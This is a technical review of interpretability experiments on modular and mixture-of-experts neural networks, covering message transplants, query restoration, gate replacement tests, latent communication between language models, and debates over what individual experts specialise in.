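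A variant with three receivers gives further evidence against relaying. The receivers had records of people's locations, colours and access rights, so a single message about who held an object implied a different answer for each receiver. Transplanting one message produced all three combined answers in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% without the transplant. The three receivers never all copied the donor's answers in the same case.

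### Networks whose computation is known

These results would mean little if a transplant produced Z in every network. He and Wu therefore built reference networks of two designs, in which the architecture determines where the answer can be computed. In the relay design, the sender first receives a copy of the receiver's records, and the part that writes the answer has access only to the sender's message. The sender must therefore work out the answer. In the combining design, the sender transmits information about the person, and the receiver uses it to look up its own records. The researchers trained two networks of each design and tested each on 1,024 cases:

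| Design | Correct | Correct with the channel at zero | Y after transplant | Z after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1,024 and 1,024 | 27 and 62 | 1,024 and 1,024 | 0 and 0 |
| Combining | 1,024 and 1,024 | 269 and 262 | 0 and 0 | 1,024 and 1,024 |

All four networks were perfectly accurate and depended on their channel, but the transplant distinguished the two designs in every case. Both designs are extreme cases, so this result doesn't show how well the test would measure a mixture of relaying and combining.

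The researchers also ran a blind check on 16 trained models, some of which had senders or receivers with access to both sets of records. They gave the models random code names and compared the transplant results with those of a separate test, in which they randomised one module's records and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. The two tests gave the same result for all 16 models. Every model combined information rather than relaying it, so this check shows only that the transplant test does not detect relaying where there is none.

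### Restoring and installing queries

The transplant could affect the answer through the receiver's queries or by changing the receiver's internal state directly. To separate these routes, He and Wu controlled the broadcast and the queries independently in the last round. They "restored" the original queries while leaving the transplanted message in place, and they "installed" the queries that the transplant had produced while leaving the original broadcast in place. The number of combined answers, out of 2,048, depended only on the queries:

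| | Original queries | Queries from the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original broadcast | 9 | 1,990 |
| Transplanted broadcast | 9 | 1,990 |

Restoring the queries brought back the model's complete original output in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. Installing them reproduced the output of the full transplant, also in 2,047 cases.

Together, the two tests show that the change in the queries is both necessary and sufficient for the effect here. Neither test alone would show both. For example, suppose the size of the effect were b · q, where b is 1 if the broadcast comes from the transplant and 0 otherwise, and q is defined the same way for the queries. Restoring the queries would then remove the effect completely, but installing them alone would do nothing, because the effect would need both changes.

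The queries also encode a particular person's identity. When a second donor gave the football to a third person, Cara, installing only that donor's queries produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without them. Random changes to the queries, equal in size to the change made by restoration, left 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect in place.

The model's design may have favoured this mechanism, because its final layer directly receives the text of the record the receiver has just read. The researchers removed that connection and trained four more models. These models combined facts just as reliably, but the receiver now used the message over several rounds. On combinations of facts that never occurred in training, restoring the queries in the last round alone undid 487 of 547 changes, and restoring them in all three rounds in which the receiver could use the message undid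 546.

### Two models that differ only in their training data

The sender in the main models could not read the location records, so it could not have worked out the answer. He and Wu then trained two models in which the sender could read both kinds of record, which made relaying possible. These two models had the same architecture, starting parameters, order of examples and amount of training. While training one of them, they replaced the receiver's answer records with random ones in every two-fact example, but left the question, the sender's copy and the correct answer unchanged. Both models had intact records at test time.

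The results below are out of 512 questions. The ordinary swap used a separate set of 512.

| | Trained with intact records | Trained with randomised records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 512 | 511 |
| Correct with the channel at zero | 121 | 45 |
| Followed the donor in an ordinary swap | 512 | 512 |
| Y after a three-answer transplant | 0 | 511 |
| Z after a three-answer transplant | 512 | 0 |

Both models are almost perfectly accurate, and ablation shows that both depend heavily on the channel. The relaying model gave fewer correct answers with the channel set to zero, as the relay designs did among the reference networks, but a researcher could not tell from that difference alone how either model computed its answers. The ordinary swap changed both models' answers to the donor's every time. Only the three-answer transplant showed that the first model combined the message with the receiver's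 records and the second relayed a finished answer.

Changing the records at test time confirmed this. In the relaying model, the answer followed changes to the sender's copy in 1,168 of 1,171 trials and never followed changes to the receiver's records. In the combining model, the answer followed changes to the receiver's records in all 1,171 trials and never followed changes to the sender's copy.

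Randomising every example is a strong intervention because it makes the receiver's records useless in training, so the researchers trained four more models with randomised records in only a quarter of the two-fact examples. All four still relayed. Over two test sets, two of them gave the donor's answer in at least 508 of 512 cases. The other two gave it in 428 to 482 cases and gave the combined answer in 17 to 44.

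A simple calculation suggests why a quarter was enough. If a randomised record names one of four places with equal probability, a model that combines is right in

0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.81

of the training examples, while a model that relays is always right. The training loss therefore favours relaying even though the receiver's records are correct most of the time. With intact records, both methods are always right and the loss favours neither.

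In that tied case, training consistently produced combining. Four models whose sender could read everything, and four whose receiver could, gave Z in 97% of cases. Eight more models with the same access, trained from random starting values, combined in at least 501 of 512 cases. In the standard training, half of the questions in each batch needed only one fact, so the receiver had to learn to look people up in its own records anyway. This may have made combining easier to learn, but the experiments don't test this.

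Relaying was the better rule for the randomised training data, but it becomes a shortcut if someone later updates only the receiver's records. If that update moved Bill from the hospital to the garden, the relaying model would still answer "hospital" from the sender's old copy. The training examples had determined which module's records the model relied on, and its accuracy on ordinary test questions did not reveal this.

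### Unused and replaceable channels

A trained network can also ignore its channel almost completely. He and Wu trained two models on short stories about people who moved around and picked up objects. In both models, one module could read all the records. Both models answered every test question correctly. Setting the broadcast to zero for all modules changed none of 2,048 outputs, and replacing it with a donor's broadcast in all four rounds also changed none. One module could find both facts by itself, so the modules didn't need to exchange information.

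These models still used the shared channel through their final layer, which could read it directly. Setting the channel to zero at that layer made 405 of the 2,048 answers wrong. The modules were using it to deliver output rather than to exchange information. Switching off the whole channel would have shown that the models depended on it, and a researcher could have concluded that the modules were communicating.

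The opposite mistake is possible when a network has a second route. The two models mentioned earlier lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the main channel was set to zero. In both, a direct connection joined the two modules that read records, and the researchers had set the main channel to zero in half of the training examples. A transplant through that channel changed 76 and 134 answers to Z, while random noise of the same size changed only 3 and 2.

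These models were used to receiving zeros and had learned to answer without the channel, so they lost only 22 and 6 correct answers when the broadcast was zeroed. They lost 96 and 84 when it was replaced with a broadcast from another input. The second route also carried usable content, since transplants through it changed 171 and 123 answers to Z. Restoring the receiver's queries undid the effect of transplants through either route, so the query test shows where the network uses a message but not which route delivered it.

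### A test on a pretrained language model

He and Wu applied the test to a model they had not designed, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answered a question about ownership with a person's name. It then received a list of names and locker codes and had to give the code for the person it had just named. The name in its first answer served as the message.

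The researchers replaced the model's internal vector for that name at an early layer with the vector from a donor. The model then gave the combined answer, the new person's code in the original list, in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. It gave the donor's own answer in only 11 cases, up from 5.

In attention, the weights with which the model reads the list play the role of the receiver's queries. Restoring the original attention weights in layers 20 to 27 undid 71 of the 72 changes in the output, and installing the transplant's weights reproduced 71 of them. Both tests succeeded in 70 cases, compared with 2 for random weight changes of comparable size.

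The effect is clear but weaker than in the small models. The combined answer appeared in 55% of cases, although the model answered 78% of the original questions correctly. The text of the name was still in the conversation, and blocking the model's access to it reduced the number of correct answers only from 100 to 69. The model therefore had other ways to find the code, and a transplant at one position might not control all of them.

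### Earlier tests of content and listening

The transplant is a special case of an interchange intervention, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as running a model on one input while giving chosen variables the values they would have on another. The method comes from research on causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler model of how it might work. In the example, the simple model first finds the holder and then finds the holder's location. If the chosen variable is the holder, the simple model predicts Z.

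*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) provides the formal framework. A network implements the simple model if matching interventions on the two always lead to matching answers. Networks rarely match perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures approximate agreement by the share of answers that match. The 97.2% above is a measure of this kind, for one variable and one way of choosing inputs.

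He and Wu credit several earlier studies of language models with the idea of choosing inputs for which rival explanations predict different answers. They added a rule for selecting the inputs in advance, the reference networks, and tests of the receiver's queries. They also compared the output after the transplant with the model's actual answer on the donor. In 1,994 cases where this comparison could distinguish the explanations, the output matched the donor answer 12 times and was Z 1,969 times.

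Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) drew a related distinction earlier, in research on communication between artificial agents. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* separates "positive signaling", where a message is related to what its sender observes or does, from "positive listening", where the message changes the receiver's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on games in which both could send a symbol before choosing an action, and the payoffs changed at random every round.

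The agents appeared to communicate because their symbols predicted their own actions. On a measure of how much a symbol revealed about its sender's next action, the smallest game scored 0.202. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent received it. The symbols the agents had tried to send still scored 0.198, because the same internal layers fed both the action and the symbol. With separate networks for the two, the score fell to 0.028.

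In the ordinary games, changing a symbol had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of rounds with the smallest payoff tables and in more than 99% with the largest. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommended measuring how much the receiving agent's action changes when an experimenter changes the message. They also warned that setting messages to zero can give misleading results when testing for communication.

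A test of listening would have detected the unused broadcast described above, but it could not distinguish relaying from combining, because a receiver that only passes on a finished answer is also highly sensitive to the message.

### Similar tests on larger models

Several studies in 2026 applied content swaps to larger language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested systems in which one model passes another its cache, the vectors its attention layers have stored for earlier text. In one task, the first model had a list of random pairings that the second needed in order to answer. Qwen3-8B was correct on all 1,500 trials with the right cache, but on 11% with a cache from another example.

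The cache's content made almost no difference when the second model could solve the problem alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either cache. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, setting the cache to zero lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The MedQA score therefore depended on having a well-formed cache, but hardly on whether that cache came from the right question.

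These swaps can show that a message's content is used, but not how. With the wrong cache in the pairing task, 64% of the outputs matched the other example's answer, as expected if the answer was relayed. But a random name in the second model's question would almost never appear in another example's list, so combining would give no particular answer to compare with the relayed one.

The same test gave very different results in three cache-passing systems. The right cache outperformed a mismatched one by 88.9 points in LatentMAS and by 9.0 points in KVComm, but the test detected no difference in C2C. A channel may therefore transmit little useful content even when the receiving model needs it.

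Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted the distinction between signaling and listening to such systems. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, adding messages changed accuracy by only −1.00 point in total, but this was the sum of two larger effects:

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

A message from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and replacing it with the right problem's message raised accuracy by 5.17 points. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a net loss of 1 point. On the same model and benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found an advantage of only 1.52 points for the right content. Their estimate is probably more reliable because they used 500 problems in each of five runs, while the smaller study used 100, although the two set-ups may differ.

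Some experiments also follow a message into a later step of computation. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) splits a lookup task between two copies of Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by repeatedly revising it. One copy had the number of the requested slot, and the other had a table of ten codes. The first had to send a request before the second could send back the right code. The copies answered every question correctly when they exchanged messages repeatedly, but only 10.8% when they had a single exchange at the end, about the same as with no messages.

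The request therefore changed what the second model looked up, much as a message changes the receiver's queries in the football example. But Gazzaev and colleagues trained their channel with labels for the requested slot and the returned code, so their result shows what such a channel can carry, not what it would carry if trained only on final answers.

The closest parallel is in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026), which connected four modules in a chain to do arithmetic. All four were based on the same language model with half a billion parameters. The first module received a starting number, and each later one could apply an operation and send the result on. All results wrapped around at 17. For example, if the last operation was 3x + 12 and the incoming message stood for 1, the answer was 15. Replacing that message with one that stood for 3 should change the answer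 to 3 · 3 + 12 = 21, which wraps around to 4.

Marincat trained ten pairs of networks. In each pair, the modules of one network could read only their own parts of the problem, while the modules of the other could read all of it. In nine pairs, the restricted network did better on new combinations of operations by at least 20 percentage points. Marincat also replaced messages in six of the restricted networks. When the replacement stood for the same number as the original, the later modules behaved as before in 94% to 100% of cases. Replacements that stood for a different number moved the answers toward the predicted ones.

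One unrestricted network also solved the new combinations well and failed without its channel, but messages that should have stood for the same number were not interchangeable. An ablation would have shown that both kinds of network depended on the channel, while the transplants showed that the two kinds used different codes.

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026), a follow-up with sixty networks, confirmed the large advantage of restricted access. All 18 of the restricted networks that Marincat examined followed the predicted changes on every eligible case. A case was eligible only if the network had originally answered it correctly. Marincat cautions that this does not prove that the code caused the better performance. The restriction also assigned each module its part of the problem, and the experiments did not fully separate the effect of this assignment from the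 effect of hiding the rest.

These results seem to conflict with those of He and Wu, whose modules combined their information even when one of them could read everything. But Marincat's unrestricted modules could all read the complete problem, and most of the networks memorised the training combinations without learning to handle new ones. Extra access may do less harm when only one module has it and every fact changes from input to input.

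He and Wu suggest testing internal representations in much larger models next. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a set of representations that language models can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these representations in its model Claude, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. This is evidence that those functions depend on the representations. A three-answer transplant would also need a known part of the model that uses the representation and a task with a predictable combined answer.

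### What the test requires

To use the transplant test, a researcher must know where the message is, which part of the network receives it, and what answer would result from combining it with the receiver's information. The first two are often easy to find in composed networks, because their modules have identifiable outputs. The expected answer is easy to work out for footballs and locker codes but hard for open-ended tasks. If one module describes a photograph and another writes a story about it, a researcher can't work out which story a transplanted description should produce.

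The evidence for reliable three-answer tests comes mostly from small synthetic worlds. The main models trained on worlds with four people, four objects and four places. They also worked on worlds twice that size without further training, and the transplant gave Z in 973 of 1,024 cases, but those worlds still consisted of short statements in the same fixed form. The paper appeared on 20 November 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the work.

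A single transplant can also miss content that is spread over several messages. In two models with a different kind of shared channel, transplanting one message gave Z in only 235 and 213 of 512 cases, while transplanting all three useful messages gave Z in 432 and 416. A low rate after one transplant is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use its messages.

The three predicted answers have to differ, which is impossible in a yes-or-no task like the earlier one about video clips. A researcher could instead use two kinds of donor. With the first kind, only relaying would change the answer, and with the second, only combining would. A network that ignored its messages would keep its original answer with both. This design needs more cases because a single answer would not show how the network used the message.

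## Testing whether the choice of module matters

A network can use the content of every message and still gain nothing from how it weights them. The three-answer transplant changed a message but not its gate, so it tested only the message. To test the choice of module, an experimenter changes the gates and keeps the messages fixed.

### Replacing the gates

There are several ways to do this in a finished network:

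- Average gates: each module keeps its average weight over many inputs, but the weight stops varying.
- Another input's gates: the weights vary as much as before but no longer match the input.
- Equal weights: both the variation and the average preference disappear.
- Swapped gates: each module gets the weight meant for the other.

The invented video network shows what to expect from each. Let the modules send +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and let the sign of the weighted sum be the answer, with a coin toss if the sum is zero. The accuracies are then:

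| Gates | Always A | Follow the tag | Learned routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Average over all clips | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| From a random other clip | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Swapped | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.50 |

With average gates of 0.80 and 0.20, the sum has A's sign whenever the modules disagree, so the network behaves as if it always chose A. Gates taken from another clip do more harm than average gates do, because they sometimes select B when only A has the information.

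Both replacements leave a fixed preference unchanged, so if accuracy falls under either, the network was benefiting from variation in its gates. Equal weights are a poorer test because they also remove a useful average preference, so accuracy falls even in the network that always chose A.

None of the replacements separates learned routing from tag-following, which gives nearly the same numbers in every row. To separate them, the experimenter has to change only the supposed routing variable, either in the clip itself or through the choice of donor. If the donor clip has the same tag but a different intact track, a tag-following router produces the same gates for both clips, so the answer cannot change. Under learned routing, the donor's gates select the module that performs at chance, and accuracy on these clips falls to 0.50. If the donor has the same intact track but a different tag, accuracy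 falls to 0.50 under tag-following, and the answer stays the same under learned routing.

These tests, like removing a message, can put a trained network into states it didn't encounter in training. Training a new network with fixed or random gates avoids this problem, but it tests whether the choice of module matters for the task, rather than in the original network. Training a new network also has two other complications.

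Fixed gates do not prevent selection, because a module can reduce the magnitude of its message. If the uninformed module sends 0 instead of a guess, equal gates give a sum of 0.5 · (±1) + 0.5 · 0, which always has the right sign, so accuracy is 1.00.

Training with a random router affects what the modules learn as well as which one is chosen. Modules that train on random samples of the same inputs will tend to learn the same thing. If a learned router does better, some of the advantage may come from more specialised modules and some from choosing well among them. Comparing the two routers on the same frozen modules would isolate the effect of the choice.

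### Equal weights in the football network

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* includes a direct test of this kind on the questions about people and objects. In each round, the router divides a total weight of 1 among four modules and an empty slot. In the round whose message the receiver uses last, the routers of four models trained less than the main ones put between 95.6% and 99.5% of the weight on the module with the missing fact.

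Which module is needed depends on the question. "Where is the football?" requires a message from the module with the ownership records, while a question about which object is in a given place requires one from the module with the location records. The weight moved to the module that was needed and otherwise hardly changed between inputs. This is what learned routing predicts, with the type of question as z.

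He and Wu then fixed all five weights at 1/5 and trained matching models from the same checkpoints, on the same examples in the same order. The results for the main models, out of 2,048 questions, were:

| | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct with the channel at zero | 488 | 495 |
| Combined answer after transplanting one message | 1,990 | 1,835 |
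| Combined answer after transplanting all three useful messages | 2,001 | 2,001 |

The learned router improved the result by five questions. It mainly concentrated the useful content in one message, whereas the equal-weight models spread it over several rounds.

A finished model with a learned router still needs that router. In the four models with less training, the researchers set the weight on the informed module to zero in that one round. Correct answers out of 512 fell from 333–364 to 168–266, depending on the model and on where the weight went instead.

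Equal weights probably suffice in the retrained models because the combined vector has enough room to keep the modules' messages separate. If A sends (a, 0) and B sends (0, b), equal weights produce (a/2, b/2), and a later layer can double either number to recover it. If each module sends a single number, the network gets only (a + b)/2 and cannot separate the two. The messages in this network contain 640 numbers, and two of the four modules have no records to report. A network that added hundreds of full messages with equal weights would have much more trouble separating them. The designers had also fixed which module answers each type of question, so the router never had to learn that part of the selection.

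### Gates for humour and sarcasm

Learned gates made little difference in a multimodal network either. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, classified humour and sarcasm from a speaker's words, voice and video. They first found which source worked best alone on each dataset. The vector from that source goes to its classifier unchanged, while attention adds information from the other sources to each weaker source's vector. Each classifier then scores the possible answers, and a gating network weights the three sets of scores.

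They compared learned gates with fixed gates that followed the ranking of the sources (0.50 for text, 0.30 for sound and 0.20 for video on two of the datasets) and with equal gates:

| Dataset and text encoder | Learned | Fixed by rank | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHuSE (humour styles), BERT | 74.74% | 74.99% | 74.86% |
| MultiHuSE, E5 | 78.06% | 78.52% | 78.02% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour), GloVe | 70.72% | 70.32% | 69.42% |
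| MUStARD (sarcasm), BERT | 82.61% | 81.74% | 81.88% |
| MUStARD, E5 | 83.33% | 82.03% | 81.88% |

Learned gates never led by more than 1.45 points. On MultiHuSE and MUStARD, the standard deviation across the five test splits was larger, at 1.7 to 4.5 points. On UR-FUNNY, the figure for learned gates is the best of five random seeds. The average over all five was 69.70%, only 0.28 points above the single run with equal gates.

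The learned gates varied widely between examples. On MultiHuSE, one news headline got a text weight of 0.97, and a joke about changing a light bulb got a sound weight of 0.90. Kenneth and colleagues interpret such cases as the gates adapting to how reliable each source is for the example. That may be right, but equal gates scored within 0.04 points of the learned ones in the same configuration.

The size of the scores may explain this. Suppose the text classifier puts the right answer 4 points ahead and the sound classifier puts it 0.5 points ahead. With equal gate weights, the text classifier still has eight times the influence, so a classifier with a small lead counts for little even when the gate doesn't reduce its weight.

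The connections between the sources mattered more than the gates. With the same E5 features, a network in which all three sources attended to each other scored 74.32%, 3.7 points below the new design. Its text pathway alone reached 55.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for a text-only model. Kenneth and colleagues attribute the drop to interference from the weaker sources, although they acknowledge that the network's shared classifier was not optimised to work with one source at a time.

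### Separation without better answers

Gates can also settle into a very clean pattern while the answers stay the same. In *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, Jeong (2026) built small networks with two memory banks and trained them on two tasks. In one, the network had to recall values paired with 32 keys. In the other, it had to continue a repeating count from 0 to 9. Jeong intended each task to use its own bank, and measured "cross-talk", the share of attention that went to the wrong bank.

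In five of the seven versions, cross-talk stayed at about 0.25 throughout training. The other two had a buffer that kept a running average of recent context. In the full version, cross-talk fell from 0.252 to 0.010 within one pass through the training data and ended at 0.002. In all seven versions, recall accuracy was between 4.7% and 5.3%, and counting accuracy was 100%.

This is weak evidence that separation is useless, because counting was too easy to show an improvement and Jeong attributes the low recall scores to the network's limited capacity. Training also included a strongly weighted loss term that rewarded using the right bank, so the separation was not unsupervised. The paper lists a cross-talk of 0.253 for an ordinary transformer with no banks, which makes the starting value hard to interpret. The results do show that sharp routing alone is not evidence of better answers.

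### Exchanging what the modules hold

A permutation test moves content between modules to find out whether they are interchangeable. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, ran such a test on SyncNet, a network that answers questions about simple images. Each module takes part of the image and has its own recurrent parameters. It also has a "phase", a vector of length 1 that changes as the network computes. The phases determine the weights. Module k receives

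r_k = (1/M) · Σ_j m_j · cos θ_jk

where m_j is the message of another module j, θ_jk is the angle between the two phases, and M is the number of other modules. A message from a module with the same phase therefore counts fully, one at a right angle does not count, and one with the opposite phase counts negatively. A separate head module, which cannot access the image, receives messages in the same way and produces the answer.

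The researchers changed the trained network in four ways. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two tasks. In Sort-of-CLEVR, the questions are about coloured shapes. In SQOOP, they are about whether one object is in a given position relative to another, and the test questions use pairs of objects that never appeared together in training questions.

| Change | Sort-of-CLEVR | SQOOP |
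|---|---|---|
| Hold each phase at its starting value | −42.7 | −22.8 |
| Give all image modules the same phase | −41.9 | −24.2 |
| Permute the phases between modules | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| Permute phases and image content together | −31.9 | −23.2 |

The second change makes the head give every image module the same weight, so it serves as an equal-weights test. Accuracy fell to chance on SQOOP, and on Sort-of-CLEVR it fell to about that of a model given no image. The trained network therefore relied on its weighting, and in particular on how the phases evolved, since holding them fixed lowered accuracy about as much.

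Retraining again gave a different result. When the researchers replaced phases with weights computed from the modules' content and trained from scratch, accuracy was 90.7% to 91.1% on Sort-of-CLEVR and 70.2% to 72.5% on SQOOP, compared with 91.9% and 72.9% for the original. This comparison is less informative about choice than the one in the football network, because the content-based weights also varied from input to input. It shows that the network did not need phases, but not whether it needed a choice of module.

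Permuting the image content lowered performance by 31.9 and 23.2 points, even though each phase moved with its content, so the modules were clearly not interchangeable. Willems and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence of specialisation, but the task may hardly require specialisation. A network whose image modules all shared one set of recurrent parameters lost only 1.2 and 5.9 points when trained from scratch, and its smaller number of parameters may explain some of that loss.

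A permutation test of this kind also doesn't identify the rule behind the weights. Modules can become different under learned routing, a fixed preference or a proxy cue, and swapping their contents would hurt performance in all three cases.

### Geometry or expertise

In mixture-of-experts language models, the choice of expert affects performance. In the routing testbed with eight languages, for example, a reference router had a lower loss than every learned router. Researchers disagree about what learned routers respond to and whether an expert has a role that a person could name.

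Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's arithmetic. With P as the router's matrix and h as a token's vector, the scores of two tokens differ by

P · h_i − P · h_j = P · (h_i − h_j)

If the two vectors are close in the directions P responds to, they produce similar scores, and the router picks similar experts except when experts' scores are nearly tied. On this view, specialisation comes from how the model arranges its internal vectors rather than from the routing mechanism.

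Vectors don't have to be similar for a router to treat them the same way. Suppose the difference between two experts' scores depends only on the first number in the vector. The router then treats (1, 0) and (1, 5) identically, even though they are far apart. The paper's abstract calls similar vectors "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the paper's measurements on five models support only "sufficient". Tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different vectors.

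This argument is compatible with learned routing. Earlier layers compute the vectors, and if one direction in those vectors encodes z, a linear router can follow z perfectly while its routing still reflects geometry. Three experiments challenge expertise more seriously, because expert use in them did not follow the subject of the text.

The first used solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 language models. For each solution, the researchers found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the expert assignments in a mixture-of-experts model. They then measured the overlap between sets as Salomone and colleagues did for Command A+. If two solutions each rely on 20 experts and share 15, they use 25 between them, and the overlap is 15/25, or 60%. Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems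 by the same writer.

The second experiment repeated each input up to 12 times. With more repetition, the router sent texts from unrelated domains to more similar sets of experts. Repeating a text leaves its subject unchanged, so the router must have been responding to something else as well.

The third was a removal test on gpt-oss-20b. In the last layers, Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Pruning up to two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, whatever the subject, but the loss rose substantially on text that included the model's generated answers. The removed experts mattered much more for writing answers than for processing prompts. Studies that record expert use only on prompts could miss this difference.

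### One role or many

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts do have roles, but narrower ones than a subject such as biology. One of their examples is closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

They first tested how cleanly individual neurons represent a concept. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, they trained simple classifiers to detect each concept using 1 to 64 neurons. In an expert, one neuron was often nearly as good as many. In ordinary models, which have one large block per layer instead of experts, a single neuron did much worse. The experts' advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, also did better than a related ordinary model with 7 billion.

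The method somewhat favours experts. For each concept, the researchers used the best result from any layer and, in mixtures of experts, from any expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so it had 1,024 chances to produce a high score, while an ordinary model had one per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They acknowledge this filtering and present the comparison as one of upper limits.

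Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label hundreds of experts from the passages where each had the largest effect on the model's combined vector. They supported the labels with direct logit attribution, which estimates how much an expert's message directly raises the score of a given next word. They called this causal evidence, but it is weaker than a removal test because it leaves out the message's effects through later layers. This omission matters in OLMoE, where Engmann and colleagues found that the size of an expert's message predicted its effect on the final scores well only at the last layer.

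Lasy and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that each expert serves many unrelated purposes. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into a large number of features that people can often interpret. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it, and counted how many of about 50 groups of similar features these fell into. An expert with a single subject would have a count of 1. Random features would average

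50 · (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The actual averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Experts were therefore more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. One responded both to "spices and herbs" and to instructions in the programming language C. The method may overstate the variety, because it assigned each feature to at most one expert. If several experts shared a broad feature, such as one for medical text, it would appear on only one expert's list.

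### Where the accounts conflict

The two groups also report very different success in predicting when an expert is active. According to Lasy and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. When Lasy and colleagues applied a version of that method to their own test, it did much worse:

| Description of the expert based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Many features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
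| Passages where the expert has most effect (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A list of its most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Much of the gap between 0.8 and these figures could come from the tests themselves. F1 depends on how common positive cases are:

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

A description that detects 80% of positive cases and wrongly accepts 20% of negative ones would have an F1 of 16 / (16 + 2 + 2) = 0.80 in the test by Herbst and colleagues, which has 10 cases of each kind. In the test by Lasy and colleagues, which has 15 positive and 85 negative cases, the same description would have an F1 of 24 / (24 + 17 + 3) = 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also required a closer match between passage and description, and they caution against comparing the absolute scores.

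The remaining difference is what counts as activity. Herbst and colleagues selected passages where an expert's message was longest after gating, while Lasy and colleagues tried to predict every occasion on which the router selected the expert. An expert could write strongly when a bracket needs closing and only weakly on a wide range of other tokens. A description of its largest effects would then differ from a description of when it is selected, though both would be accurate. Testing whether a description predicts every selection penalises descriptions of the largest effects, and on OLMoE 19% of the labels produced by the method of Herbst and colleagues were so narrow that they scored zero.

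Narrow roles are also compatible with the overlap among mathematics solutions. If experts handle operations such as closing brackets, solutions to different problems should use many of the same experts, because they all contain brackets. The experiment is evidence against the idea that experts specialize in particular problems, but neither of the other two groups proposes that.

Removal tests show that some experts matter for a recognisable purpose, as the 16 experts in Command A+ did for Arabic. Lasy and colleagues accept such results, including one in which removing a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off. But they argue that an expert shown to contribute to one behaviour may also contribute to others. This seems right, and it applies to most of the evidence for narrow roles.

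The disagreement is over whether an expert's selections outside its narrow label matter. If they do, the label leaves out much of the expert's work. If the expert contributes almost nothing on those tokens, the many features that predict its selection may reveal more about the router than about the expert. A removal test could help decide. Researchers would take the tokens on which the router selects an expert, divide them into those that fit its narrow label and those that don't, and replace the expert with the router's next choice on each group separately. If the expert has a narrow role, the damage should appear mainly in the first group, and if it has many roles, in both. Because most removals did little harm in OLMoE, the test would need many tokens or a layer where single experts have large effects.
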